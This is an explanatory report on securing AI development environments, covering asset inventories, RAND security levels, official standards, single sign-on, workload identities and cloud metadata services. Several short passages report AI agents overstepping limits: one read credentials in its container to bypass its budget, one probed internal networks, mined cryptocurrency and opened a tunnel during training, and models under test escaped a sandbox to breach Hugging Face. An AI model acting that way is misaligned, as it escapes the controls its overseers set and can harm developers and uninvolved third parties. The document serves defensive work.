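# Securing AI development environments: access control, segregation and secure defaults

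## What an AI development environment contains and why it is hard to secure

An AI development environment is the set of machines, accounts, data stores and services that people use to build, train and test AI models before, and separately from, serving them to customers. It holds much of what a company most needs to protect: the training data, the code, the passwords that connect its systems, and the model itself, which is a collection of files that someone can copy. Securing the environment means deciding which people and programs may use each of these, and making sure that a mistake in one place does not expose all the others.

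Much of securing an AI development environment is ordinary computer security, but the way AI researchers work makes it harder. They run code from strangers, move enormous datasets, share scarce hardware, and increasingly hand work to AI agents, which are models that use tools and run commands on their own.

### From raw data to a released model

*Landseer* (2026), a paper on defences for machine learning, divides the work into four stages: data processing, training, testing and deployment. *Let It Flow* (2025) gives a real example, describing how Alibaba built its coding agent ROME.

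They began by choosing about one million code repositories from GitHub, the public code-sharing site, and collecting their bug reports and fixes. The first corpus came to more than 200 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and cleaning cut it to 100 billion. This stage uses download servers and bulk storage. The stored assets are the raw files, including any personal or licensed material in them. The users are data engineers, often alongside contractors who label or supply data, and service identities, which are accounts that belong to programs or jobs instead of people. A nightly download job, for example, logs in with a service identity.

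The data then goes to processing workers, which are machines that unpack, convert and filter it, usually unattended. A workload is any running job, whether it processes data, trains a model or tests one. For ROME, AI agents did a good part of the processing. One drafted exercises from bug reports and code, another built a working software setup for each exercise and ran its tests, a third reviewed the result, and a fourth recorded other agents attempting the exercises. The output was 76,000 exercises and recordings.

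Each exercise had its own container, a package that holds a program with its files and settings but shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same machine. Hostile code can use a fault in that shared core to escape its container. A virtual machine is more isolated because it imitates a whole computer, including the operating system.

Researchers try out ideas in notebooks, which are web pages that mix code, results and notes and run the code on a machine elsewhere. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes test attacks that his team at IBM carried out for clients. He warns that notebooks can contain credentials for other services, and in one of his scenarios a notebook contained the plain-text password to the server that tracked experiments. Passwords are secrets, as are any keys or tokens that grant access to whoever holds them.

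Training runs on a cluster, a group of computers that software manages as one, assigning each job to whichever machines are free. The expensive parts are the accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which do the arithmetic. ROME's first round of training used about 500 billion tokens and its second about 300 billion. Administrators configure a cluster through its control plane, the interfaces that set up cloud accounts, clusters, networks and permissions. An intruder who gets into the control plane can grant themselves access to every other part of the environment.

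A training job periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not waste days of work. Each checkpoint contains the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Checkpoints accumulate in storage, and a half-forgotten one from last week may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

In the next stage, evaluation, the most active users are the models under test. OpenAI's technical report on a breach in July 2026 describes a research system that gave each training or evaluation run a separate container. Inside it, an agent could have a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages, though some workloads had no internet access or tools. Packages came through a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores public software so that workloads need not contact the internet. The container was meant to be a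 sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code.

Approved model files go into a model registry, from which teams take them for further testing or deployment. Hawkins points out that the registry typically holds the best-performing models, so an intruder can use it to identify which ones to steal or alter. A release job, also running under a service identity, copies the chosen model to production, which is outside the development environment.

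*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists eight roles in a secure version of this pipeline, all for people, including business stakeholder, solution architect, data scientist, data engineer and dedicated security engineer. An access plan for a pipeline like ROME's would also need a role for the agents, because they built training data, which would be a data engineer's job under *SecMLOps*.

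### Who may do what

Authentication establishes who is asking for access, as when a hotel receptionist checks a guest's passport. Authorisation determines what that person may do. The guest's key card, for example, opens room 214 and the gym but not room 215. Least privilege means giving each person, service or agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. A cleaner's card that opens one floor and stops working at the end of the shift follows this principle.

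Environment segregation keeps research, training, testing and production apart, so that a breach of one does not give access to the others. A product or template is secure by default when its settings are safe as delivered and a user must act to weaken them. In their *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the British and American cyber security agencies (NCSC and CISA) and their partners ask suppliers to make the most secure option the default.

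A thief with a stolen secret passes authentication because the secret is valid. The damage then depends on the secret's reach, which is everything its holder can read, change or run, directly or indirectly. Reach is easy to underestimate. In Hawkins's scenario, the data scientist had an account for notebooks. A notebook held the password to the tracking server, and that server gave access to the model registry, so the account's reach included the company's models, regardless of its own permissions.

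### What differs from ordinary software

A program can normally read a data file, such as a spreadsheet of customer addresses, without running any code from it, but loading many machine-learning files can run code. Python's pickle, a common format, stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, so opening the file carries out whatever instructions someone put there. The *Security Policy* for PyTorch, a widely used training library, states that "Pytorch models are programs". The developers of Apache Spark, a data-processing system, compare loading a model from an untrusted source to running a program downloaded from the internet, and add that on a cluster the code may run on many machines at once. NCSC and CISA likewise want developers to treat imported weights as untrusted third-party code.

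Safer ways of loading models help, but they can have flaws of their own. In the policy that accompanied version 2.6, the PyTorch maintainers said that their restricted loader was, to their knowledge, secure. In January 2026, the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) recorded a flaw in that loader, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. A crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory and potentially run an attacker's code. Datasets can also carry code, either in a script that comes with the data or in a configuration file that the processing software interprets.

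Training jobs also need to read a lot of data. An online shop's checkout program looks up one customer at a time, so somebody might notice if it suddenly read the whole customer table. A training job normally reads the whole table, so least privilege protects less here than it does elsewhere. It can still stop the job from altering the data or opening other projects' datasets, but anyone who takes over the job can use its permissions to read an entire corpus, and the copying may look like normal work.

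Cost also leads teams to share clusters. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) puts the price of one A100, a common training chip, at three to four dollars an hour on cloud platforms, and a cluster may hold hundreds of chips, so owners don't want them to sit idle. But the software used for sharing often does not isolate the teams. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python work across a cluster. Its *Security* page states that it can schedule many jobs together but does not try to isolate them, and that it has no access controls between the developers who use it. Engineers at Google Cloud have published a way to partition one large cluster among teams, each with its own Ray cluster inside. They say this is enough only when the code is trusted and the teams trust each other with their data, and they advise separate clusters otherwise. The main argument against segregation in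 AI work, and a serious one, is that separate clusters cost more, because one team's idle chips cannot run another team's jobs.

Reusing a machine for successive jobs creates a similar problem. The PyTorch maintainers test outside contributions on machines that may run one outside contributor's code and then another's. The first contributor's code could leave something behind to spy on the second's, so the maintainers keep valuable credentials out of the code repository's built-in secrets store.

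Many of the tools are also hard to secure because they were written for a closed laboratory network where everyone knew each other. For speed, PyTorch's functions for training across several machines accept connections from anywhere without checking or encrypting them, so anyone on the same network can run code with the privileges of the person training the model. The server in TensorFlow, another training library, is also meant only for internal communication. Ray runs any code it receives, and its developers rely on the surrounding network to isolate it.

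Ray's developers dispute that this behaviour is a flaw. They argue, coherently, that it is the product's purpose and does no harm behind a proper network boundary. But many users never build that boundary. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work for the security company Oligo, reported more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of their first study. The figure calls for some caution because it counts all exposed servers, including decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers, and because Oligo sells protection against this sort of attack. Since version 2.52, Ray has offered token login, which its developers present as an addition to network isolation, not a replacement for it.

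The newest difference is that AI agents write and run much of the code. An agent may find and use a secret in its container with no outsider involved. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents did AI research under a fixed budget. Shortly after starting, one agent, running on Opus 5, listed its container's settings and found the credentials that paid for its own operation. It used them to send requests to about 14 other models, bypassing both the budget and the only route the experiment allowed. A second AI system monitoring the run reported this, and the researchers stopped the requests after 15 had succeeded, at a total cost of six cents. The security failure was leaving a broad credential where an agent with a reason to save its budget could read it.

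The developers of ROME, an AI agent, were first warned of a problem by their cloud provider's firewall, well outside the agent's sandbox. It flagged attempts to probe the internal network from their training servers, along with traffic typical of cryptomining, which is the use of computing power to earn digital currency. The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. When they matched the firewall's timestamps with the training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one episode, it had opened a tunnel to an external address, a connection from inside that can let outsiders in past a firewall. No prompt had asked for any of this. The developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

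### Four kinds of harm

Theft is the most familiar harm, and it does not require a break-in. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. A judge upheld that conviction but acquitted him of espionage, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing the theft conviction. Nothing visibly goes missing in this kind of theft, because the owner still has the original.

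An attacker can tamper with the model, the data or the code. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, the testers replace a stored model file with one that runs their own command when the company deploys it. Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing, may be harder to find than a planted command because the damage appears only in the model's behavior.

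Intruders can misuse computing power without touching any files. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, records that intruders used exposed Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency between September 2023 and March 2024. A large bill or a slow cluster may reveal such intruders, but the group that Lumelsky and Elbaz followed in 2025 limited its processor use to about 60 per cent to avoid being noticed.

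Finally, an attack on others can start from the environment. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets. The victim of such an attack may have no relationship with the environment's owner and no say in how well the owner secures it.

### How a breach usually proceeds

These harms differ, but they often result from the same four steps. An intruder enters one system, steals a credential, moves to other systems connected to the first (lateral movement), and then causes the harm.

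Hawkins's notebook scenario follows this order. The testers start with a deceptive email and work their way to a data scientist's workstation, where they take the scientist's credentials for the notebook service. They find the tracking server's password in the notebook, move laterally to that server and download the models from it. The middle steps can repeat, since each new machine may hold another secret. Hugging Face's side of the July 2026 breach also fits this order. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a malicious dataset that ran code on a processing worker, after which the intruder collected cloud and cluster credentials, moved into several internal clusters and reached internal datasets.

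An intruder does not need a sophisticated attack at every step. In the notebook scenario, the intruder sends a deceptive email, then uses valid passwords on systems that work as designed. A defender therefore has several chances to stop the intruder, and a first entry need not lead to theft if the credential it yields gives access to very little.

In the *RSIGym* experiment, the researchers had put the AI agent inside the environment and given it permission to run code. A workload like this doesn't need to break in, so the first thing that can go wrong is what would usually be the second step of an attack, gaining access to a credential within reach.

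## Decide what to protect, against whom and to what standard

A company cannot judge what a stolen credential would expose until it knows what it owns and where everything is. It therefore needs to start with an inventory, an up-to-date list of its assets. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires an inventory that also shows how the assets connect. These connections matter because an attacker may be able to use one asset to reach another. In Hawkins's scenario, a company that left them out of its inventory could have rated the notebook service as minor, although it gave access to the model registry.

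### Drawing up the inventory

Each line of the asset inventory needs an owner, a location and a sensitivity rating. The owner is a named person who decides who gets access and must explain any unexpected copy. The location should cover everywhere the asset is stored, including backups and copies in researchers' own folders. To rate sensitivity, the owner can ask what would happen if an outsider read the asset, if somebody altered it, or if it disappeared. The answers can differ a good deal. For example, a public dataset isn't secret, but an altered copy can still spoil a model trained on it.

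A first version for a pipeline like ROME's might look like this:

| Asset | Likely owner | Where to look | Why it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Head of the model team | Model registry, test machines, serving machines | A thief can run the model at once, without its owner's monitoring |
| Checkpoints | Lead of the training run | Cluster storage, backups, personal folders | Late ones are nearly as good as the finished model |
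| Training data | Head of data engineering | Bulk storage, processing workers, suppliers' systems | It may include personal or licensed material, and altered records can change the model |
| Algorithmic insights | Head of research | Code, documents, chat, slides, people's memories | A rival can apply them to every later model |
| Evaluation answers | Head of evaluation | Test repositories, scoring services | A model that can read them passes without having the ability |
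| Credentials | Team that runs the service they open | Secrets store, notebooks, container settings, code | Each is as sensitive as the most sensitive thing within its reach |
| Control plane | Head of infrastructure | Cloud and cluster administration accounts | Whoever holds it can grant themselves everything else |

A list of what to protect rarely needs just one entry for "the model", because laboratories keep many versions. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a spring 2026 essay on the security of models that companies use internally, lists several kinds that outsiders never see. Some have no safeguards, so that staff can test what the model can do. Researchers train others, known as model organisms, to deceive or cheat so that they can study the behaviour. A stolen copy of either kind could be more dangerous than the version on sale, yet laboratories may never evaluate the risks of these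 models because they don't intend to release them.

The essay's remedy is an automated check of every internal model, covering its capabilities, the systems it can use, and what a thief could do with it. Anthropic published such an inventory in its February 2026 risk report, but apparently grouped models by name. A version with its safeguards removed could therefore appear in the same entry as the public version, hiding the difference that matters most to a security team.

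### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, treats keeping weights on a small number of closely watched servers as a precondition for many other controls. The report gives two reasons why a company can do this. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and somebody may notice. Very few people also need the file itself, because most work with a model consists of sending it inputs and reading its outputs, which an interface can allow without letting anyone copy the weights.

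It doesn't work for algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to clean training data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier RAND work to cover them. A training recipe may exist as code on several laptops, as an internal document and as knowledge in its developers' heads, so a thief can steal the code or the document, or get a developer to talk. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the shortest. Participants in the study's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

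The authors suggest four properties for judging how exposed an insight is, and an inventory can record them in place of a single location:

- how complex it is, since a person can memorise a simple one
- how many people need it for their work
- which forms it exists in
- whether outsiders can infer it from the way the product behaves

Stolen weights and stolen insights are also useful to a thief in different ways. With the weights, a thief can run the model the same day. An insight helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to use it, but they can use it repeatedly. For example, someone who stole reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, before it was published could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

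Because insights can't be physically locked away, the main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that each team sees only what it needs. At the lower levels of protection, this is an informal habit of not sharing sensitive research with the whole company. Higher levels add formal lists of who belongs to each compartment, then separate encryption for each, and finally a rule that nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments.

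### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

How much protection an asset needs depends on who is likely to attack it. RAND's scale for assessing this is now commonly used in AI security. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors for obtaining model weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the great majority of them somewhere.

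The team then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. For each class, experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack would be against an average technology company. A defence belongs to the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 for the attack it is meant to stop. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for state agencies, so a company that expects only criminals can set those eight aside.

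The levels are cumulative:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Scale of one operation | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, monitoring of copies, outside reviews |
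| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with inside access | Weights usable only through a restricted interface, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output, four layers |
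| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

SL4 also adds confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data while a program is using it, even from the machine's administrator. Many of the experts independently named this as the best next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

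Strength against one attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company may have excellent protection against hackers and still lose its model through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server. SL2 does not account for insiders, whom the RAND team calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND's security levels cover only the theft of model weights, which limits their use for securing a whole development environment. They leave out data poisoning and other tampering, so a company at SL3 cannot assume equal protection against sabotage or against attacks that start from its own machines. The upper levels are also less well supported, because the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some believed SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most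 capable states. RAND offers the levels as a guide to what experts expect, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### Where laboratories stand

In 2024 the RAND team reported that many organisations already had many of these measures, especially the lower-level ones, and that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Two years later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4. Anthropic, for instance, had described allowing only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It had also limited outbound bandwidth, but through the network rather than through the hardware as SL4 requires.

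That estimate is one writer's judgement, not the result of an inspection, and the incidents in the same essay suggest it may be generous. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then in limited release, through access Anthropic had given a contractor. A month earlier, a misconfigured publishing system had revealed information about the model before Anthropic meant to announce it. SL3 is supposed to withstand criminal syndicates, and neither failure appears to have required anything like their resources.

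Others are more pessimistic. A former member of Anthropic's security team gave a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, and cited companies' incentives as one reason the problem is so hard. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page about a project it hosts, current best practice falls short of SL5, and AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches that level.

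### The SL5 standard of 2026

The project is starting with the requirements that take longest to meet, chiefly those for buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March, and the SL5 Task Force updated it in June. The updated version covers only these slow requirements, with 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. The task force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to.

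The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world, in buildings that meet US government rules for rooms where secret intelligence is handled. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave must fit inside one facility and run only code that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed. A physical limit on bandwidth slows anything leaving the enclave. Research experiments, including those that AI models write and run, take place outside the enclaves on confined machines with few privileges.

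Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their draft. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough against a hostile state without government help. The bandwidth limit could rule out training one model across several sites, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Commercial chips do not yet meet the requirements, and since new security features take years to develop, laboratories would have to press chip makers for them now. They include no measures specific to a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out, although they count that as a form of insider threat and expect the defences against spies to help.

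### What the official texts require

RAND's levels are a private organisation's benchmark. The official texts are broader and usually less demanding, and several draw on guidelines NCSC and CISA issued in 2023. Those guidelines advised developers to control access to models, data and pipelines during research as well as deployment, to segregate environments that hold sensitive code or data, and to make the most secure option the default. The British government followed with a voluntary code of practice in January 2025, which ETSI developed into a technical specification that April and a full European standard in December.

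ETSI tells developers to evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures to secure APIs, models, data, and training and processing pipelines", but leaves the choice of measures to them. (An API is an interface through which programs use a service.) RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a catalogue for organisations building AI systems, is more specific. It recommends permissions based on a person's role, multifactor login "for all cloud data access", and a rule that only authorised users may start or change a training run. It also applies least privilege to people, giving them access to sensitive data "only as needed".

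ETSI is firmer about separate environments. Developers "shall also create dedicated environments for development and model tuning activities", with technical controls to enforce separation and least privilege. Training data from non-public sources may be present only in the training and development environments. For example, a company that copies customer records used for training to a demonstration server breaks this rule, even if the server has a good password. RAND's catalogue includes a more general measure, "Segment networks to isolate sensitive infrastructure", but does not specify the boundaries.

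Secure defaults get the least attention. The 2023 guidelines address them directly, and RAND's 2024 scheme includes security by default at SL2, along with default encryption of network traffic. ETSI's standard has no provision on secure defaults. Its closest requirement is to reassess threats whenever someone introduces or updates a setting, which helps only if someone notices that an existing setting was unsafe from the start. A company working from the ETSI text should therefore add a rule that new notebooks, clusters and storage block access by default.

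The American equivalent is unfinished. NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. Overlays select and adapt the controls for particular kinds of system. The page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including "Security Controls for SI Developers". (NIST dropped "Securing AI Systems" from the project's name in October 2026 because an executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) At its last update, on 20 October 2026, the page offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026 on predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. Developers therefore still have no official overlay to apply. The SL5 standard uses the same catalogue, but it comes from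 the private task force.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the security requirement as "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for the models and their physical infrastructure throughout the life cycle, to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. The chapter also covers insider risks.

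Of these texts, only the EU's code is directly backed by binding law. The code is optional, but providers must comply with the AI Act and may show that they do in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, including by recalling a model.

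In ETSI's standard, "shall" marks what an organisation must do to meet the standard. Companies are obliged to meet it only if a contract or law requires them to. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any standards that conflicted with it. ETSI did not write the standard for academics whose systems will never be deployed. NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions in its overlays as they like.

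### Security and the speed of research

Because so little of this is binding, most companies decide for themselves how strict to be, and the usual argument against strictness is that it slows research. Strict security does make research harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable constraints from the third of their five levels for insights, and expect security to reshape how an organisation works at the fourth and fifth. The fifth level bans remote work on the protected insights, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site. The rule against belonging to two top compartments is especially awkward, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Many researchers also spend their day writing and running code interactively, which the SL5 standard prohibits in its weight enclaves.

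Limits on AI agents also have drawbacks. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that an agent is riskiest when it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. One precaution is never to give a single agent all three abilities, but he acknowledged that an agent with fewer abilities is less useful. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI developers support, so he has reason to take the developers' productivity seriously.

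The best reply to the objection is that controls should match the sensitivity of the asset. The SL5 standard applies its strictest rules to the weights and lets experiments run elsewhere with more freedom. RAND makes a similar point about how many people should have access to weights. Some of its experts wanted to cut that number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A well-designed interface eases the conflict by letting many people use a model without being able to copy it. A company can also choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and, for insights, the second level of their own scale.

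This answers most of the objection for weights, because they are easy to separate from everyday work. It answers less of it for insights, which are part of that work. Protecting insights means restricting conversations, documents and travel, and no interface can remove the need for those restrictions. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed on the need for strong security and on its drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the benefit outweighed the drawbacks for a particular organisation, and they relied on judgement rather than measurements of lost research time.

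The approach also fails if the ratings are wrong. A researcher's test machine may hold no valuable data but still contain a credential that opens the model registry. The company then has to protect the machine as strictly as the registry or, more easily, remove the credential.

### Two companies, two levels

Suppose a company with 30 employees adapts open models to summarise letters for medical clinics. Anyone can download the models it starts from, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of weights that are already public. The company's most sensitive asset is the set of patients' letters it trains on. The adapted weights come next, partly because an attacker can sometimes infer training data from a model's outputs. The cloud credentials come third; a thief could use them to run up a large bill.

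The company's probable attackers are opportunists who scan the internet for exposed servers and leaked passwords. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to spend a year on it, so SL2 suits it. SL2 mostly requires well-known practices done thoroughly, and a cloud provider can supply some of what is needed, such as guarded data centres. The company would probably have to pay an outside firm for other parts, such as qualified security staff available at all times. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and any employee might be tempted to look up a neighbour's letter. The company should therefore apply some SL3 controls to the letters alone, with a short list of people who may open them and someone who regularly reviews the access log.

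Under ETSI's definitions, the company is a developer because it adapts a model. If it follows the standard, it needs a dedicated environment for tuning. The security chapter of the EU code is very unlikely to apply to the company.

A frontier laboratory has unreleased weights that states may want, model versions without safeguards, and insights that took years to develop. SL3 is a sensible minimum for its whole development environment, because criminals and insiders can begin an attack from any part of it. The unreleased weights and the versions without safeguards need SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes something close to this for internal models riskier than the company's public ones. The laboratory probably cannot reach SL4 at once. RAND generally advises completing one level before spending heavily on the next, but starting early on anything that takes years.

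If the laboratory expects its models to automate AI research, it should start work now on the buildings, chips and vetting in the SL5 standard, even if it never activates the rest. A team that experiments on small public models can work under much lighter rules on separate machines, as long as no credential on those machines gives access to the laboratory's weights.

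## Grant narrow access and use short-lived credentials

Access control keeps everyday credentials from reaching valuable assets. A company starts by setting up one login system for all staff and roles that match their tasks, then gives each workload its own identity. Next, it introduces temporary rights for unusual jobs, requires a second person to approve access to weights, and regularly removes unused rights. The order matters because a company cannot sensibly approve a request for its weights if it isn't sure who is asking.

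### One login for all staff

With single sign-on, staff log in to one identity service, which confirms who they are to the notebook service, the cluster and the model registry. When someone leaves, an administrator closes one account instead of a separate one for each service. But an intruder who takes over that login can reach every service it opens, so it needs more protection than a password. After a breach at Mixpanel, then one of its suppliers, OpenAI advised organisations to turn on multifactor login at the single sign-on layer.

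Multifactor login is much weaker when the extra factor is a six-digit code, because a fake login page can collect the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant login prevents this by using a cryptographic key stored on the person's device or on a small hardware token. The real site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the page it is showing, and the device signs the two together. The real site rejects a signature made for the fake address, even if the victim doesn't notice that the page is fake.

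Requiring a key at login helps less once an intruder controls the workstation, as Hawkins's testers did, because the browser may already be logged in. Sensitive services should therefore require the key again before a risky action, such as downloading a model.

Single sign-on also fails when a service lets users log in another way. The tracking server in Hawkins's scenario accepted its own password, so a strong central login would not have protected it. Administrators can find these bypasses by checking each service's login records for successful logins that don't appear in the central records.

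### Roles for tasks, labels for projects

Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles and then assigns people to those roles. For instance, a data engineer may write to the raw data, while an evaluator may run a model but not copy it. This makes access easy to check, since a person's roles show what they can do.

Role-based access becomes awkward when projects change every week. With four kinds of task and 12 projects, a company needs 48 roles to keep the projects apart, and each new project adds four more. Someone has to create these roles, assign people to them and delete them when projects end. An overworked administrator will be tempted to create a single "research" role that gives access to all 12 projects.

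Attribute-based access control instead decides access by comparing facts about the person, the resource and the request. A single rule can let data engineers write to any dataset that shares their project label, whether there are 12 projects or 40. When a researcher changes projects, an administrator changes one label. The drawback is that nobody can quickly tell who can open a particular dataset, because the answer depends on the current labels. Anyone who can edit labels can also grant access, whatever their job title. For example, a researcher could open a confidential dataset to everybody by relabelling it as a public demonstration.

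Research teams usually do best with a dozen or so roles to describe tasks, which change slowly, and labels to describe projects. The labels should come from the company's register of projects and have an end date, and researchers should not control them. Access to model weights should be limited to a plain list of named people, because a labelling mistake there would do too much damage.

Role-based access is failing if the number of roles grows faster than the number of staff, or if nearly everyone has the same role. When access depends on labels and those labels are out of date, people can still open the data of a project they left months ago.

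### A separate identity for each workload

Programs need the same access controls as people, but they often get weaker ones. Suppose 200 workloads share one credential that can write to 50 code repositories. That creates 200 × 50 = 10,000 write paths, or ways for a workload to alter a repository. Giving each workload its own service identity, with write access to only one repository, reduces the number of write paths to 200.

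Estimating risk from the number of access paths also requires a leak rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each workload has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking its credential in a given month. The chance that at least one of the 200 workloads leaks is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, whether they share a credential or have separate identities. A leak of the shared credential exposes all 50 repositories, so the expected number exposed each month is about nine, but with separate identities each leak exposes only one repository, so the expected number is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2.

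Separate identities also make a breach easier to investigate and stop. When 200 jobs log in under one name, investigators can't tell from the records which job an intruder used, and cancelling the credential stops all 200. A team in the middle of an expensive training run may therefore delay cancelling it. Intruders do look for credentials of this kind. In July 2026, an intruder at Hugging Face reached several that the company's services used.

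Two hundred identities are a lot to manage if people create them by hand. The software that starts jobs can instead create an identity with each job and delete it when the job ends. The template for those identities then needs watching, because every new job inherits any over-broad permission in it.

### How a job gets a token without a stored secret

A job could prove its identity with a key saved in a file, but anyone who copies the file can use the key, perhaps for years. Cloud providers offer another way, usually called workload identity federation:

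1. The cluster starts the job and gives it a signed statement that names the job's identity, the service the statement is meant for and the time it expires. The job never has the private key that the cluster signs with.
2. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider's token service.
3. The token service checks the signature with the cluster's public key, checks the intended recipient and the expiry time, and looks up the permissions for that identity.
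4. It returns a token that works for a short time, often an hour. The job repeats the exchange before the token runs out.

The lookup in step 3 is the weak point. An administrator in a hurry may write a rule that accepts any job from the cluster instead of one named job, which lets every notebook on the cluster obtain the training job's rights. The mistake appears in the token service's records as requests from jobs that have no reason to make them.

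Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen token. A 90-day token stolen at a random point in its life has an average of 45 days left, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Short lifetimes help most when a token turns up later in a log, a backup or an old notebook. They help little against an intruder inside the running job, who can use the token at once and then request the next one.

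For training jobs that run for weeks, short-lived tokens with reliable automatic renewal, tested before the run starts, are better than long-lived tokens. Teams sometimes prefer long-lived tokens because a failed renewal at night could stop the run, but a recent checkpoint limits how much work is lost.

### Close the metadata service to jobs that don't need it

A cloud metadata service is an internal address that programs on a cloud machine can contact to learn about that machine. It supplies harmless facts, such as the machine's name and region, but also temporary credentials for the identity an administrator has attached to the machine. Programs don't need a password, because running on the machine counts as proof, and that is equally true of every program there. If six containers share a machine and nothing blocks their access to the service, any of them can obtain the machine's credentials.

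In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Microsoft security researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026) reconstructed a theft of this kind from the records of the company's service for Kubernetes, the software used to manage many clusters. A malicious package arrived in a group of containers that was serving a model, and 86 seconds later identity credentials had left the cluster. The attack did not need a catalogued software flaw or an escape from the container. Each step looked like ordinary work, because AI jobs install packages at runtime thousands of times a day, and legitimate programs contact the metadata service at the same address and with the same form of request as the attack did.

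They add that one such group of containers can yield credentials for other workloads in the cluster, the systems that build and release software, and the cloud control plane. Their example comes from production, but training and evaluation jobs also install packages and use cloud identities.

Closing the metadata service would have helped much more than an hour-long token, since 86 seconds is about 2 per cent of an hour. The cluster's network rules should block the service's address for all containers by default, and jobs that need cloud access should get their tokens through the exchange of signed statements. The machine's own identity should have almost no rights, in case somebody reaches it anyway.

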